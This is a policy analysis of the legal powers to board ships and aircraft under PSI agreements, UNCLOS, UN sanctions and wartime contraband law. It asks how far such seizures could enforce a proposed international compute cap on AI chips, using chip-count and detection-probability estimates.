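The United States can board some foreign ships under separate agreements with the countries that register them. *Sailing Into Uncharted Waters?* (Persbo and Davis, 2004) lists the first two as those with Liberia and Panama in 2004. Both countries run flags of convenience, registries open to foreign-owned ships. These registries are so large that a few agreements could cover much of the world's shipping.

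Boese counted eight agreements by October 2007. The Bahamas has since signed one, and the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2011) records two more in 2010, with Antigua and Barbuda and with Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, bringing the total to 11.

Suppose the crew of an American warship suspects that a Liberian freighter is carrying missile parts. The US government sends a request to a contact in Liberia, identifying the ship and explaining the suspicion. Liberia can agree, refuse, ask for more information or do the search itself. If Liberia does not reply within two hours of acknowledging the request, the Americans may board. A freighter at 15 knots covers 30 nautical miles in that time, so the warship can easily stay with it. Other agreements have their own time limits and conditions.

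Liberia can still refuse a boarding under its agreement with the United States. Just Security's *Five “Blockades” and One Legal Problem*, an analysis of American naval operations in 2026, therefore overstates these agreements when it describes them as allowing boarding without separate consent from the flag state. Liberia also keeps the first right to decide what happens to the ship and the cargo, so the Americans may have to hold the goods and wait for instructions.

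### The law at sea

These agreements matter because a ship on the high seas is normally under the exclusive jurisdiction of its flag state. Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lists the exceptions. A warship may board a foreign merchant ship if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship is engaged in piracy, slave trading or unauthorised broadcasting, has no nationality, or really has the warship's own nationality. Smuggling is not on the list. The United States has not joined the convention but accepts these rules as customary law.

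A coastal state's powers increase as a ship approaches land. Persbo and Davis describe them zone by zone:

| Where the ship is | What the coastal state may do |
|---|---|
| In port or other internal waters | Search the ship and seize cargo under its own laws |
| Territorial sea, up to 12 nautical miles out | Usually stop the ship if national law makes the cargo a crime, though foreign ships have a right of innocent passage |
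| Contiguous zone, up to 24 nautical miles | Enforce customs law against ships heading to or from its coast |
| Exclusive economic zone, up to 200 nautical miles | Nothing more than on the high seas, as far as smuggled weapons are concerned |

The port state's power is the strongest because it needs nobody else's permission. But a ship that sails directly from its loading port to its buyer's country may never enter the port of a state that wants to stop it.

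After the So San, governments tried to fill the gap on the high seas through a treaty. The 2005 protocol to the convention on unlawful acts at sea, in force since 2010, requires members to criminalize transporting nuclear, chemical or biological weapons by ship. The requirement also covers equipment that would contribute significantly to designing, making or delivering such a weapon, if the person transporting it intends that use. A member that suspects another member's ship must still ask that member for consent before boarding. Members can declare in advance that they consent if they don't reply within four hours.

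Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, requires every state to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state actors, and to control exports, transit and re-export of related materials. It calls on states to cooperate against trafficking but gives them no new right to board ships. Persbo and Davis argued that the PSI needed a further resolution extending states' criminal jurisdiction beyond their territorial seas, as with piracy. They expected China and Russia to be hard to persuade, and the Council has not adopted such a resolution.

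The Council has gone further against North Korea. Resolution 1874 of 2009 asked states to inspect suspicious North Korean cargo on their territory and required them to seize any banned goods they found. On the high seas they still needed the flag state's consent, but a flag state that refused had to send the ship to a suitable port for inspection. Since 2016 states have had to inspect all cargo to or from North Korea that passes through their territory. Resolution 2375 of September 2017 allows the UN to blacklist a ship whose flag state neither consents to inspection nor sends it to port. Resolution 2397 of that December requires states to seize any ship in their ports that they have reasonable grounds to believe broke the sanctions. The Proliferation Security Initiative has published a joint statement supporting enforcement of the two 2017 resolutions.

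Even in these resolutions, the Council never gave navies a general right to board North Korean ships by force. Instead, it created consequences for flag states that refused to allow boarding.

### Aircraft and the Bangkok seizure

Officials cannot board an aircraft in flight, so their ability to intercept its cargo depends on where it lands and whose territory it crosses. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, each state has complete sovereignty over its airspace. It may order a civil aircraft there to land if it has reasonable grounds to think the flight serves a purpose inconsistent with the treaty's aims, and it may search foreign aircraft when they land or depart. It may not shoot at a civil aircraft that disobeys. Over the high seas, only the state that registered the aircraft has authority to order it to land.

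Thailand used these powers in December 2009, when an Ilyushin Il-76 cargo plane registered in Georgia landed at Bangkok's Don Mueang airport to refuel on its way from Pyongyang. The papers described the cargo as oil-drilling equipment, but Thai officers searched the plane and found about 35 tonnes of weapons, including rockets and rocket-propelled grenades.

The officers acted on a tip from a foreign intelligence service, which press reports identified as American. Their legal basis was Resolution 1874, adopted six months earlier, which banned North Korea from exporting any arms. Thailand's own law on possessing weapons of war also applied. Thailand had not yet endorsed the PSI, but it did not need to be part of the initiative to make the seizure.

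Thailand kept the weapons and moved them to an air force base. It told the UN that the plane's papers listed Tehran as the destination, which Iran denied. Thailand charged the five crew members, four Kazakhs and a Belarusian, who said they had not known what they were carrying. In February 2010 prosecutors dropped the charges, citing good relations with the men's home countries, and Thailand deported them. Seizing the cargo was much easier than punishing anyone for it, even though Thailand held the plane, the crew and the weapons.

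The plane was also vulnerable because a heavily loaded Il-76 could not have flown from Pyongyang to the Middle East without refueling, and Thailand was on the way. Chip smugglers can avoid this weakness, since a flight from Kuala Lumpur to Hong Kong needs no fuel stop.

A state on the route can also refuse the plane permission to cross its airspace before it takes off. Boese describes how, in June 2007, an unnamed country refused passage to a Syrian plane due to fly to North Korea and back. The United States had shared its suspicion that the plane would collect missile-related cargo. The flight did not take place. This approach is much better suited to stopping a special flight by a suspect operator than a crate on an airline's regular service.

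### "Dozens of interdictions"

It is hard to establish how often the PSI has stopped anything, because governments rarely publish details, partly to protect their intelligence sources. Boese reports that US officials said even they did not know about all PSI operations, because participants kept some secret from one another. In May 2008 Robert Joseph, one of the PSI's architects, and Brendan Melley, a former White House official, claimed that "dozens of interdictions" had slowed nuclear and missile programmes in Asia and the Middle East.

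That month the United States described five cases to foreign officials at a conference in Washington. The flight to North Korea was one. The others were:

| Date | Goods and buyer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | Coolers for a heavy-water reactor programme, Iran | A European government refused an export licence after an American tip |
| November 2006 | Steel plates with possible missile uses, Iran | A third country stopped the plates, which went back to the supplier's country |
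| February 2007 | US-made test equipment, Syria | Port authorities seized it after a tip and returned it to the United States |
| April 2007 | Sodium perchlorate for rocket fuel, Iran | The shipment went to an Asian port, whose government sent it back |

None of the descriptions mentions a boarding on the high seas. Licensing officers, port authorities and air traffic officials carried out the interdictions, much as customs officers and export agents have in the chip cases. Three of the five also followed a tip from the United States or another source, which fits the pattern in New Jersey and Bangkok.

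These cases do not show whether the PSI made a difference. Boese notes that four of the five transfers broke national export rules or UN resolutions, so the governments might have stopped them anyway. The claim of dozens could still be true, since five examples chosen for a briefing may not be the whole list. But without names, dates or a count of failures, nobody outside government can compare the successes with the transfers that got through.

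US officials preferred to judge the initiative by the skills and contacts that participants had built. Building these is a fair aim for a network of officials, and regular exercises could well speed up urgent requests to other countries. But this standard is much easier to meet than one based on shipments stopped.

### Recent boardings

Since late 2025 the United States has boarded ships much more aggressively than it did in the PSI's early years. Faucon and Seligman (2025) reported in The Wall Street Journal article *U.S. Forces Raid Ship, Seize Cargo Headed to Iran from China* that special operations forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean in November 2025 and seized goods bound from China to Iran. The boarding took place several hundred miles off Sri Lanka, according to TRT World's summary of the report, *US forces intercept ship, seize cargo destined for Iran from China*. US officials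 said they had tracked the shipment beforehand. The Americans destroyed the cargo and let the ship continue.

The officials described the goods as dual-use, meaning they had both civilian and military applications. The goods were supposedly for companies that buy parts for Iran's missile programme. The US command responsible declined to comment, so the public account comes from unnamed officials.

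It is unclear what law the Americans relied on. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Intercepts Ship Carrying Chinese Missile Components to Iran* (2025) argues that the seizure followed Security Council Resolution 1929, which came back into force in September 2025 when the UN reimposed its sanctions on Iran. That resolution could explain why the Americans kept the cargo, but it requires the flag state's consent for inspections on the high seas. China and Russia also reject the return of the sanctions.

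The Maritime Executive guesses that the ship was the Honestar, a Panama-flagged freighter that the US Treasury had sanctioned that month. The guess is based on little more than the timing of the sanctions and the kind of goods. If it is right, the boarding agreement with Panama might have provided the missing permission to board, but only if the parts were for missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. One official said the parts were useful for conventional weapons, which would weaken the case for relying on the agreement.

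The other boardings have mostly involved oil. In December 2025 the US Coast Guard seized the tanker Skipper off Venezuela, and in January 2026 American forces seized the Russian-flagged Marinera in the North Atlantic under a US court warrant. After that capture, a Just Security analysis put the number of seized tankers linked to Venezuela at seven. In June American forces carried out what they called a "right-of-visit boarding" of the Davina, a tanker they described as stateless, according to NDTV's *US Forces Board Oil Tanker Carrying Iranian Crude In Indian Ocean* (2026).

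A ship without nationality is the easiest to board lawfully, as with the Skipper and the Davina, although the law is unsettled on what a navy may then do with the ship and its cargo. Just Security argues that US sanctions alone give no right to board another country's ship. The same reasoning applies to US export controls. An American court could issue a warrant for a container of smuggled H100s, but that would not make it lawful to board a Panamanian ship in the South China Sea without Panama's permission.

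### Blockade and contraband

Different rules apply in wartime, and the United States used them against Iran in 2026. It began a blockade of Iranian ports on 13 April, lifted it in June and reimposed it on 14 July, according to MarineLink's *US Cracks Down on Iran Oil Blockade, Threatening Action* (2026). The blockade was still in force in November.

A blockade stops all ships going to or from an enemy's coast, whatever they carry. The law of contraband instead covers particular goods on their way to an enemy, and it allows warships to search neutral ships almost anywhere outside neutral waters. Absolute contraband is weapons and other military goods. Conditional contraband has civilian uses too, and warships may take it only if it is meant for the enemy's military or government. *Global Blockades and Unlimited Contraband Lists under the Law of Naval Warfare* (Raina, 2026) notes that many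 experts think the two world wars erased this distinction, but considers the point unsettled.

The US Navy's contraband list of 16 April, reproduced in the Joint Maritime Information Center's *Blockade Update* (2026), includes "Microelectronics and Integrated Circuits" and "Computing Systems" as conditional contraband. An AI server on its way to Iran could therefore qualify if the circumstances suggested a military use. By early June, however, the United States had not seized any ship on contraband grounds alone, according to Raina.

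Contraband law addresses diversion through the doctrine of continuous voyage, which lets a warship seize goods bound for a neutral port if their final destination is enemy territory. Traditionally the doctrine covered only absolute contraband. If it also covers conditional contraband, a warship could capture servers on their way to Malaysia for onward sale to Iran's military. The navy would still need evidence of the planned onward shipment, and getting such evidence has also been the main difficulty in the smuggling cases.

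The seizure of the container ship Touska on 19 April came closest to a test of this for electronics. The Iranian-flagged ship had called at Zhuhai in China and Port Klang in Malaysia before it tried to reach Iran. A US destroyer warned it for about six hours, fired into its engine room and sent Marines aboard, according to Fox News' *China-linked route exposed after US seizes Iran-bound ship with suspected dual-use cargo* (2026). Shipping sources thought it was probably carrying metals, pipes and electronic components, according to 24 Chasa's *Задържаният от САЩ ирански кораб вероятно е превозвал стоки с двойна употреба*, citing Reuters. Nobody had confirmed the contents, but the US could seize the ship without knowing them because it was an enemy vessel breaking a blockade.

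Most ships in the Iran blockade are turned back without being boarded. By 11 August, US forces had turned back 55 ships, disabled three and boarded two, according to Xinhua's *U.S. forces disable ship accused of breaching Iran blockade* (2026). Raina reports 115 turned back by 29 May, so the August count seems to start when the blockade resumed in July. A warship can turn a ship back by radio without finding anything on board, but this works only when the navy objects to the ship's destination. Enforcing a compute cap this way would mean stopping all trade with a country to keep out a few crates of chips.

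Prize courts, the wartime counterpart of forfeiture, are national courts that check whether a capture was lawful. Captors traditionally gained ownership of ships and cargo through them. Opinio Juris' *Prize Law Revisited* (2026) notes that among the states it discusses, only Israel has set up such courts for its blockade.

### Which powers reach AI chips

AI chips are not weapons of mass destruction, and no treaty or UN resolution bans their sale to China. On a ship bound for Shenzhen, they would be in much the same legal position as the missiles on the So San. Most of the special powers created since 2003 would therefore not apply to them.

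| Power | Does it reach AI chips today? |
|---|---|
| Search and seizure in a port or airport | Yes, if the chips or their papers break local law |
| Boarding with the flag state's consent | Yes, but keeping the chips needs a legal basis too |
| Boarding a stateless ship | Yes, though the right to take the chips is uncertain |
| PSI boarding agreements | Only if the chips are linked to weapons of mass destruction |
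| 2005 protocol on unlawful acts at sea | Only if the person transporting them intends such a use |
| North Korea resolutions | Yes, for chips going to North Korea |
| Contraband law | Only in an armed conflict, for chips going to the enemy |
| Ordering an aircraft to land | Only over the state's own territory, and with sufficient grounds |

Resolution 2397 bans the supply of industrial machinery to North Korea and defines that machinery by two chapters of the international customs code, which include computers and integrated circuits. Port authorities that found AI servers on their way there would have to seize them, even if the buyer wanted them for a civilian purpose such as weather forecasting.

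The hardest case is a claim that the chips are "related materials" under the PSI. Resolution 1540 defines the same phrase to include equipment on national control lists that could be used to design or produce nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Advanced AI chips are on the US list, and powerful computers can simulate nuclear explosions. A US official could therefore argue that an H100 already qualifies.

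Other governments would have good reason to resist this argument. It would cover almost any powerful computer, and most smuggled chips seem to go to companies that want to build or rent out commercial AI systems. China already has nuclear weapons, so a server sent there does not create a new nuclear power. A flag state that signed a boarding agreement to stop missile parts might refuse a request about servers, especially if China were an important customer of its ports or registry. Evidence that a particular order was for a weapons laboratory would make the argument much stronger.

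The Proliferation Security Initiative's joint statement (2023) mentions artificial intelligence among the technologies that could make proliferation harder to control. The concern is that AI could help people make or smuggle weapons. The statement does not add AI chips to the goods that participants promise to stop.

A state could also claim necessity, a doctrine that excuses an otherwise illegal act if it is the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril. Persbo and Davis thought it would be extremely difficult to justify stopping a single shipment on grounds of necessity, even one for a weapons programme, because intelligence about such programmes is so uncertain. The case would be weaker for one container of AI servers, which adds only a little to the computing power its buyer can already get.

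Consent remains the most practical basis for boarding a ship at sea. Suppose US agents learn that a Panamanian ship has left Port Klang for Shenzhen with 50 servers in a container. The voyage takes four or five days, long enough to ask Panama for permission or the shipowner for help. Panama would have no deadline to respond, because its boarding agreement would not cover the request. If Panama refused, the Americans would have to hope that the ship stopped at a friendly port on the way. If the ship were Chinese, there would be no chance of consent.

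Boarding would also be a poor way to find the chips. The Joint Maritime Information Center's *Blockade Enforcement* (2026) lists the bill of lading and customs clearance among the papers that American forces ask neutral ships to have ready. But both consignments seized at Kuala Lumpur airport had papers that described the servers as components. A boarding party that had the container's number could go straight to it, as the officials in Taranto did, but without the number it might have to search thousands of containers.

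The system built against weapons of mass destruction already helps chip enforcement more on land than at sea. Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act is the kind of law that Resolution 1540 requires, and customs officers used it to hold 72 servers in June 2026. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand have also endorsed the PSI, whose participants are supposed to name contacts for urgent requests. An American official is free to use the same contacts for a tip about AI chips, and the officers who received it could act within hours if their own law covered the goods.

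## What interdiction would have to achieve under a compute cap

No governments have agreed on a compute cap, but researchers have drafted several. Today an officer who finds a crate of AI servers can hold it only for a local offence, such as a false customs declaration. A cap could make it illegal in every member country to move AI chips without permission. Whether seizures could then enforce the cap depends mainly on how many chips a violator needs and how many chips smugglers try to move.

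### What the proposals say about smuggled chips

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Such proposals limit the total number of operations used in training, as some legislation does. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review, notes that the proposed limits are generally lower than those in legislation.

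The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to stop anyone from building AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China, whose members would:

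- ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP
- ban further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP
- approve and monitor any other run above 10²² FLOP
- keep every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s in a monitored facility.

Developers have already exceeded the main limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much training is dangerous and because better algorithms will get more out of the same computing power.

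The draft agreement tries to prevent smuggling mainly by tracking chips from the factory to the data centre. A member moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for the coalition's technical body to approve, and inspectors could watch the transfer. Members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the agreement. Interdiction appears only in Article XII, which lists it with cyberattacks and military strikes as a last resort.

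*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", which combines limits built into chips with a global chip registry and controls on production and sales. The paper compares licensing chips in advance to withholding tax from wages, and seizing illicit chips to collecting back taxes after an audit. It mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as a limit that regulatory proposals often cite.

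In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect great powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that could give one of them dominance, and they do not propose a cap. They worry about chips being smuggled to terrorists and small "pariah states", so they want governments to monitor shipments, track inventories and report suspicious shipments to allies. Interdiction is easier against these buyers than against a great power under a cap, because a terrorist group has no cargo aircraft of its own and would struggle to run a large data centre unnoticed.

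### How few chips a violator needs

An H100 running at 40% of its top speed, the rate used earlier for the Super Micro servers, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, or 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days. Dividing a training run's total FLOP by that figure gives the number of chips needed to finish it in 90 days.

| Size of a 90-day run | H100s needed | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | about 320 | 40 |
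| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 3,200 | 400 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | about 32,000 | 4,000 |

Forty servers are not many. They would cost about $11 million at the price Earthmade allegedly paid and weigh about eight tonnes packed. Malaysian customs officers found 72 servers in a single airport warehouse. Two racks like the one found in Shanghai would have slightly more computing power than 320 H100s. The 74 servers that were not intercepted in the Keelung case could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three weeks, if each has eight chips running at the same 40% utilization.

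Suppose smugglers try to move 290,000 H100s, the low end of Epoch AI's range for what had reached China by the end of 2025. Officials would have to stop 99.9% of them to keep the number that get through below 320, or 89% to keep it below 32,000. They probably stop less than 2% today. At Epoch AI's median of 660,000 chips, the required rates rise to 99.95% and 95%.

Some assumptions behind these figures make interdiction look harder than it is. The calculation treats all leaked chips as reaching one buyer who could connect them, but today's smuggled chips seem to go to many customers. A developer also needs chips for experiments and failed runs, so a serious programme would need more chips than the table shows.

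Under other assumptions, a violator would need fewer chips. Spreading a run of 10²⁴ FLOP over a year would take only about 80 chips. Scher and colleagues assume that training is faster than in the table, with 8-bit numbers and chips working at 50% of their top speed. On those assumptions, a 90-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 130 H100s, or 17 servers.

Breaking the 10²⁴ limit would not necessarily be dangerous, because with present algorithms the resulting model would probably be weaker than some that anyone can already download. A secret project would need far more computing power to overtake existing models, so the 89% figure is the better guide to stopping a dangerous project, and the 99.9% figure is better for preventing any violation.

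That distinction would fade as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 320 chips to train today would take about 107 next year, 36 the year after and 12 in three years, which would fit in two servers. A single invention can cause a larger drop. The transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, according to the same research.

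A cap would therefore have to fall over time to keep preventing the same abilities. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the limits, using tests of what new models can do. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, because otherwise inspectors would have to find ever smaller numbers of chips. If two servers were enough to exceed the cap, no plausible interception rate would protect it.

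Reducing the number of chips smugglers try to move helps as much as catching more of them. The next table gives the share of those chips officials would have to stop to prevent a 90-day run of each size.

| H100s smugglers try to move | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 99.9% | 98.9% | 89% |
| 29,000 | 98.9% | 89% | 0% |
| 2,900 | 89% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros mean that the run would take longer than 90 days even if every chip arrived. They don't rule out a longer run, since 29,000 H100s could finish one of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 100 days.

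Deterrence might lead many traders to give up long before officials caught 89% of shipments, because smuggling becomes unprofitable at interception rates between 12% and 83%, depending on prices in China, according to the break-even formula given earlier. But a government with a secret programme would not be trying to make a profit, and could keep going after losses that would ruin a dealer.

### A seizure as an alarm

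Officials who cannot stop a programme may still discover it. If they catch a share p of shipments, and each shipment runs the same independent risk, their chance of catching at least one of n shipments is:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If each of 60 shipments has a 5% risk of seizure, officials have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of seizing at least one. On average they would stop three, so the buyer would receive nearly all the chips, but officials would probably learn that someone was smuggling them.

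Interdiction is much more likely to detect large programmes than small ones. The 4,000 servers needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would fill about 180 consignments of 22 servers, the average size of Aperia's alleged sales. Even if officials caught only 2% of consignments, they would have a 97% chance of catching at least one. But the 40 servers needed for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would fit into two consignments. The chance of catching at least one would then be only 4% at a 2% catch rate, and about 10% at a 5% catch rate.

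Officials may also learn of the smuggling late. If each shipment has a 5% risk of seizure, an average of 19 arrive before the first is seized. If each contains 22 eight-chip servers, the buyer has about 3,300 chips by then, enough for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

Real shipments often share a source of risk, such as a forwarder, a false description or a corrupt official, and then they tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a smuggler's route is protected and never checked, and a 20% chance that officers catch a quarter of the shipments on it. The average risk per shipment is still 5%, but the chance of at least one seizure in 60 shipments drops from 95% to 20%.

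When smugglers reuse the same methods, a seizure can also help investigators trace earlier shipments, as it did in New Jersey. Smugglers who changed their forwarder and paperwork for every shipment would be harder to trace this way, but they would face a new risk each time.

A well-funded smuggler could instead send fewer, larger loads. A big cargo aircraft can carry about 100 tonnes, or roughly 480 packed servers, so nine flights would be enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If officials had a 5% chance of catching each flight, they would have a 37% chance of catching at least one of the nine. The smuggler would risk about $135 million of hardware on each flight, which a government might accept but most dealers could not.

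A seizure can warn of a secret programme only if investigators can work out who was going to use the chips. Malaysian customs has not named the buyers of the servers it found this year. As long as many dealers smuggle chips for ordinary commercial customers, another seized shipment is weak evidence of a secret programme. It would be stronger evidence under a cap that let companies buy registered chips legally, because fewer people would have an ordinary commercial reason to smuggle.

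The draft by Scher and colleagues would let members call for a challenge inspection when there is credible evidence of a violation. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials from another member could inspect vehicles leaving the site. Each country would have to accept up to 20 challenge inspections a year.

However, an inspection needs the unanimous approval of the Executive Council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, but the other government would still have to rely on its own intelligence to find out what was in the building.

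### What interdiction cannot reach

Many of the relevant chips have already reached China, where searches of new cargo cannot intercept them. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, about a twentieth of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would be enough for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate a similar range for the smuggled stock, between 100,000 and 1 million H100s.

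Their draft gives each country 120 days to find every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents and move it into a declared facility, but their timetable allows longer for small groups. Under their timetable, authorities would find groups of more than 1,000 H100-equivalents by day 10 and those of more than 100 by day 100, then continue searching for the rest into the second year. By their figures for training speed, 320 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 37 days, so the owner of a hidden group that size could break the cap before authorities were due to find it.

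Interdiction cannot catch chips that a country makes for its own use, because they never cross a border. China has an emerging domestic chip industry, but its factories still need foreign equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. There are few of these machines, and each can help make a very large number of chips, so stopping one would matter far more than stopping a pallet of servers. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, also comes from only two or three main suppliers, but it is small and light and would be much easier to smuggle than a lithography machine.

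Interdiction also can't reach rented computing power, so a cap would need both licences like those in the US remote-access rule and inspectors to check what monitored chips were doing. A customer might try to avoid those checks by splitting a run between several data centres. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which widely separated groups of chips trained a model with about a hundredth of the usual communication capacity between them. As such methods improve, smugglers will have less need to gather all their chips in one place.

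Governments can also carry chips themselves. Other states may not board a warship, or a government ship on non-commercial service, without permission, and they may not open a diplomatic bag. A military aircraft needs permission to cross another country's territory, but a flight between neighbours or over the sea might not cross a third country. The eight tonnes of servers needed for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would fit on one military transport plane.

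### Counting chips at the source

Supporters of a cap can reply that seizure would only be a backup, because a few factories are easier to watch than thousands of airports and warehouses. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and probably only two or three plants support the manufacturing process used for most of them. Scher and colleagues point to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors at a missile plant weigh, and in some cases X-ray, departing vehicles large enough to carry a missile.

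A van can hold hundreds of chips, so checking vehicles would not be enough. Inspectors would have to compare the number of chips a factory made with the number that arrived at each later stage, including packaging, testing and server assembly. They would also have to count rejects, since someone could record a working chip as defective and sell it. The draft therefore treats broken chips as working ones until officials certify that they have been destroyed.

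Once chips left the factory, members would keep a register of the location, type and serial number of the chips in each covered group. This would simplify a customs officer's job, because a lawful shipment would have an approved transfer with matching serial numbers. The officer could hold any other shipment without proving who the real buyer was. Taiwanese customs used the same logic when it held 56 servers because they lacked an export permit.

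The officer must still realise that a crate contains AI chips. A register would be more useful for noticing that chips are missing, which Malaysia cannot do now because it lacks the import records. Inspectors could visit the recorded address, look for particular machines, and switch some on to rule out dummies like those allegedly used in the Super Micro case.

The proposed register has two gaps. Members would update it every 90 days, which is long enough for someone to divert chips just after an update and finish a training run before the next one. The register would also leave out owners with 16 or fewer H100-equivalents. Twenty such owners could together have 320 H100s, enough for a 90-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft forbids people to combine exempt chips like this, but members would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales. Scher and colleagues accept the risk because they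 expect few unregistered chips to remain after members have registered the larger groups.

Location checks could reveal a loss sooner. Avellar and Grunewald rate the response-delay method described earlier as highly effective, but it cannot track a crated chip.

Officials could partly solve this by setting a deadline for each chip to be installed and responding to online checks. If a chip missed the deadline, they would visit the buyer. The shipment might have been gone for weeks by then, but they could still block the rest of the order. The checks would not locate the missing chip, because its new owner could train a model without ever connecting it to the internet.

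Avellar and Grunewald also propose asking owners, at short notice, to send back chips that officials choose at random. The formula for catching shipments applies here too. If an owner has secretly sold 10% of a large stock, a request for 30 chips has a 96% chance of including at least one that is gone. If the owner has sold only 1%, the chance falls to 26%. The method is therefore good at exposing an owner like Company-1, which allegedly sent thousands of servers to China, but weaker against small thefts from a large data centre.

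A licence built into the chip could make smuggling less worthwhile. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe "offline licensing", in which a chip does a fixed amount of computing and then stops or slows down until an authority renews its licence. The authority could refuse to renew a missing chip's licence, even without knowing where the chip was. A version that relies on firmware, the chip's built-in software, might be ready within a year, but a skilled owner could tamper with the firmware or forge a licence.

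Stronger versions will take longer. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assesses 20 hardware methods and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have the feature. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely on registers, inspections and customs checks for five and a half to eight years. Ansari also expects chip manufacturing to become less concentrated over that period, which would make factories harder to monitor.

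### When the buyer's government has signed

China does not enforce American export rules, so smuggled chips are usually safe from seizure once they reach the Chinese border. If China belonged to the compute cap agreement, its customs officers would be the last check on smuggled shipments.

A reported backlog in Hong Kong suggests that Beijing's import controls could be an effective barrier. About 600,000 licensed H200s were reportedly waiting there in November 2026. If the report is right, Beijing was keeping out nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled in by the end of 2025.

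The blocked H200s were declared cargo from sellers who wanted to stay on good terms with both governments. Stopping them was much easier than finding servers mislabeled as spare parts. In the same month, dealers in China were openly advertising smuggled B300 servers. That is only weak evidence that the police could not stop them, because selling restricted chips is legal in China and the police had little reason to try. Under a compute cap, Beijing's motive would also have to change, from helping Chinese chipmakers to restraining Chinese AI companies.

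If the Chinese government were willing to do that, it would have powers that neither the United States nor any other foreign government has in China. It could search data centres, question their staff and ask electricity companies which customers had suddenly started using several megawatts.

China's membership could also shrink the black market. Under the draft, members could normally buy AI chips from each other for use in monitored facilities, so a Chinese company that wanted to run a chatbot would have little reason to pay $3 million for a smuggled server. Smugglers would be left with customers who wanted to avoid monitoring, and might try to move a few thousand chips instead of hundreds of thousands. But the draft also allows limits on annual production. Tight limits would keep legal chips scarce and expensive, and ordinary commercial buyers would still turn to smugglers.

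None of this helps if the destination government is cheating. Its customs officers would let the cargo in, and it could leave the chips off its register. Other members would then depend on evidence it doesn't control, such as factory records, informants and seizures in transit states. If officers in Malaysia found 200 unregistered servers on their way to a state laboratory, the laboratory's government would have trouble explaining them.

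### Powers, compensation and retaliation

Article XII of the MIRI draft is poorly suited to everyday customs work. It lets a member act on credible evidence that someone is doing, or is about to do, prohibited work aimed at superintelligence. An officer who finds an unregistered crate in an airport warehouse would rarely know that much about the buyer. Malaysian prosecutors could face a similar problem under section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act.

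Routine seizures would have a better basis if every member had to criminalise exporting, carrying, storing or importing AI chips without an approved transfer, including in free trade zones. Members could also agree to respond within a few hours to requests to board their ships, as Liberia does for weapons cargo under its agreement with the United States.

A treaty does not bind countries that stay out of it, so members would gain no new right to board those countries' ships. The UN Security Council could impose duties on all countries, as it did for cargo going to and from North Korea. It has never done this for AI chips, and the United States or China could veto any attempt. If both led the agreement, a resolution would be much easier to pass, though Russia, Britain or France could still veto it.

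Taiwan would need a separate arrangement, because it makes most of the chips but is not a UN member. Scher and colleagues suggest modeling it on Taiwan's nuclear safeguards. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement that also includes the United States.

Officers will sometimes stop shipments that contain no smuggled chips. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a state that boards a ship on suspicion to compensate it if the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify that suspicion. The MIRI draft's articles on disputes and protective actions provide for a review afterwards but do not mention compensation.

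Chinese officials would probably want a firm promise of compensation before they let other countries stop Chinese cargo based on American intelligence, because of what happened to the Yinhe in 1993. The United States accused the Chinese container ship of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stuck at sea for weeks before inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. The United States refused to apologise or pay compensation.

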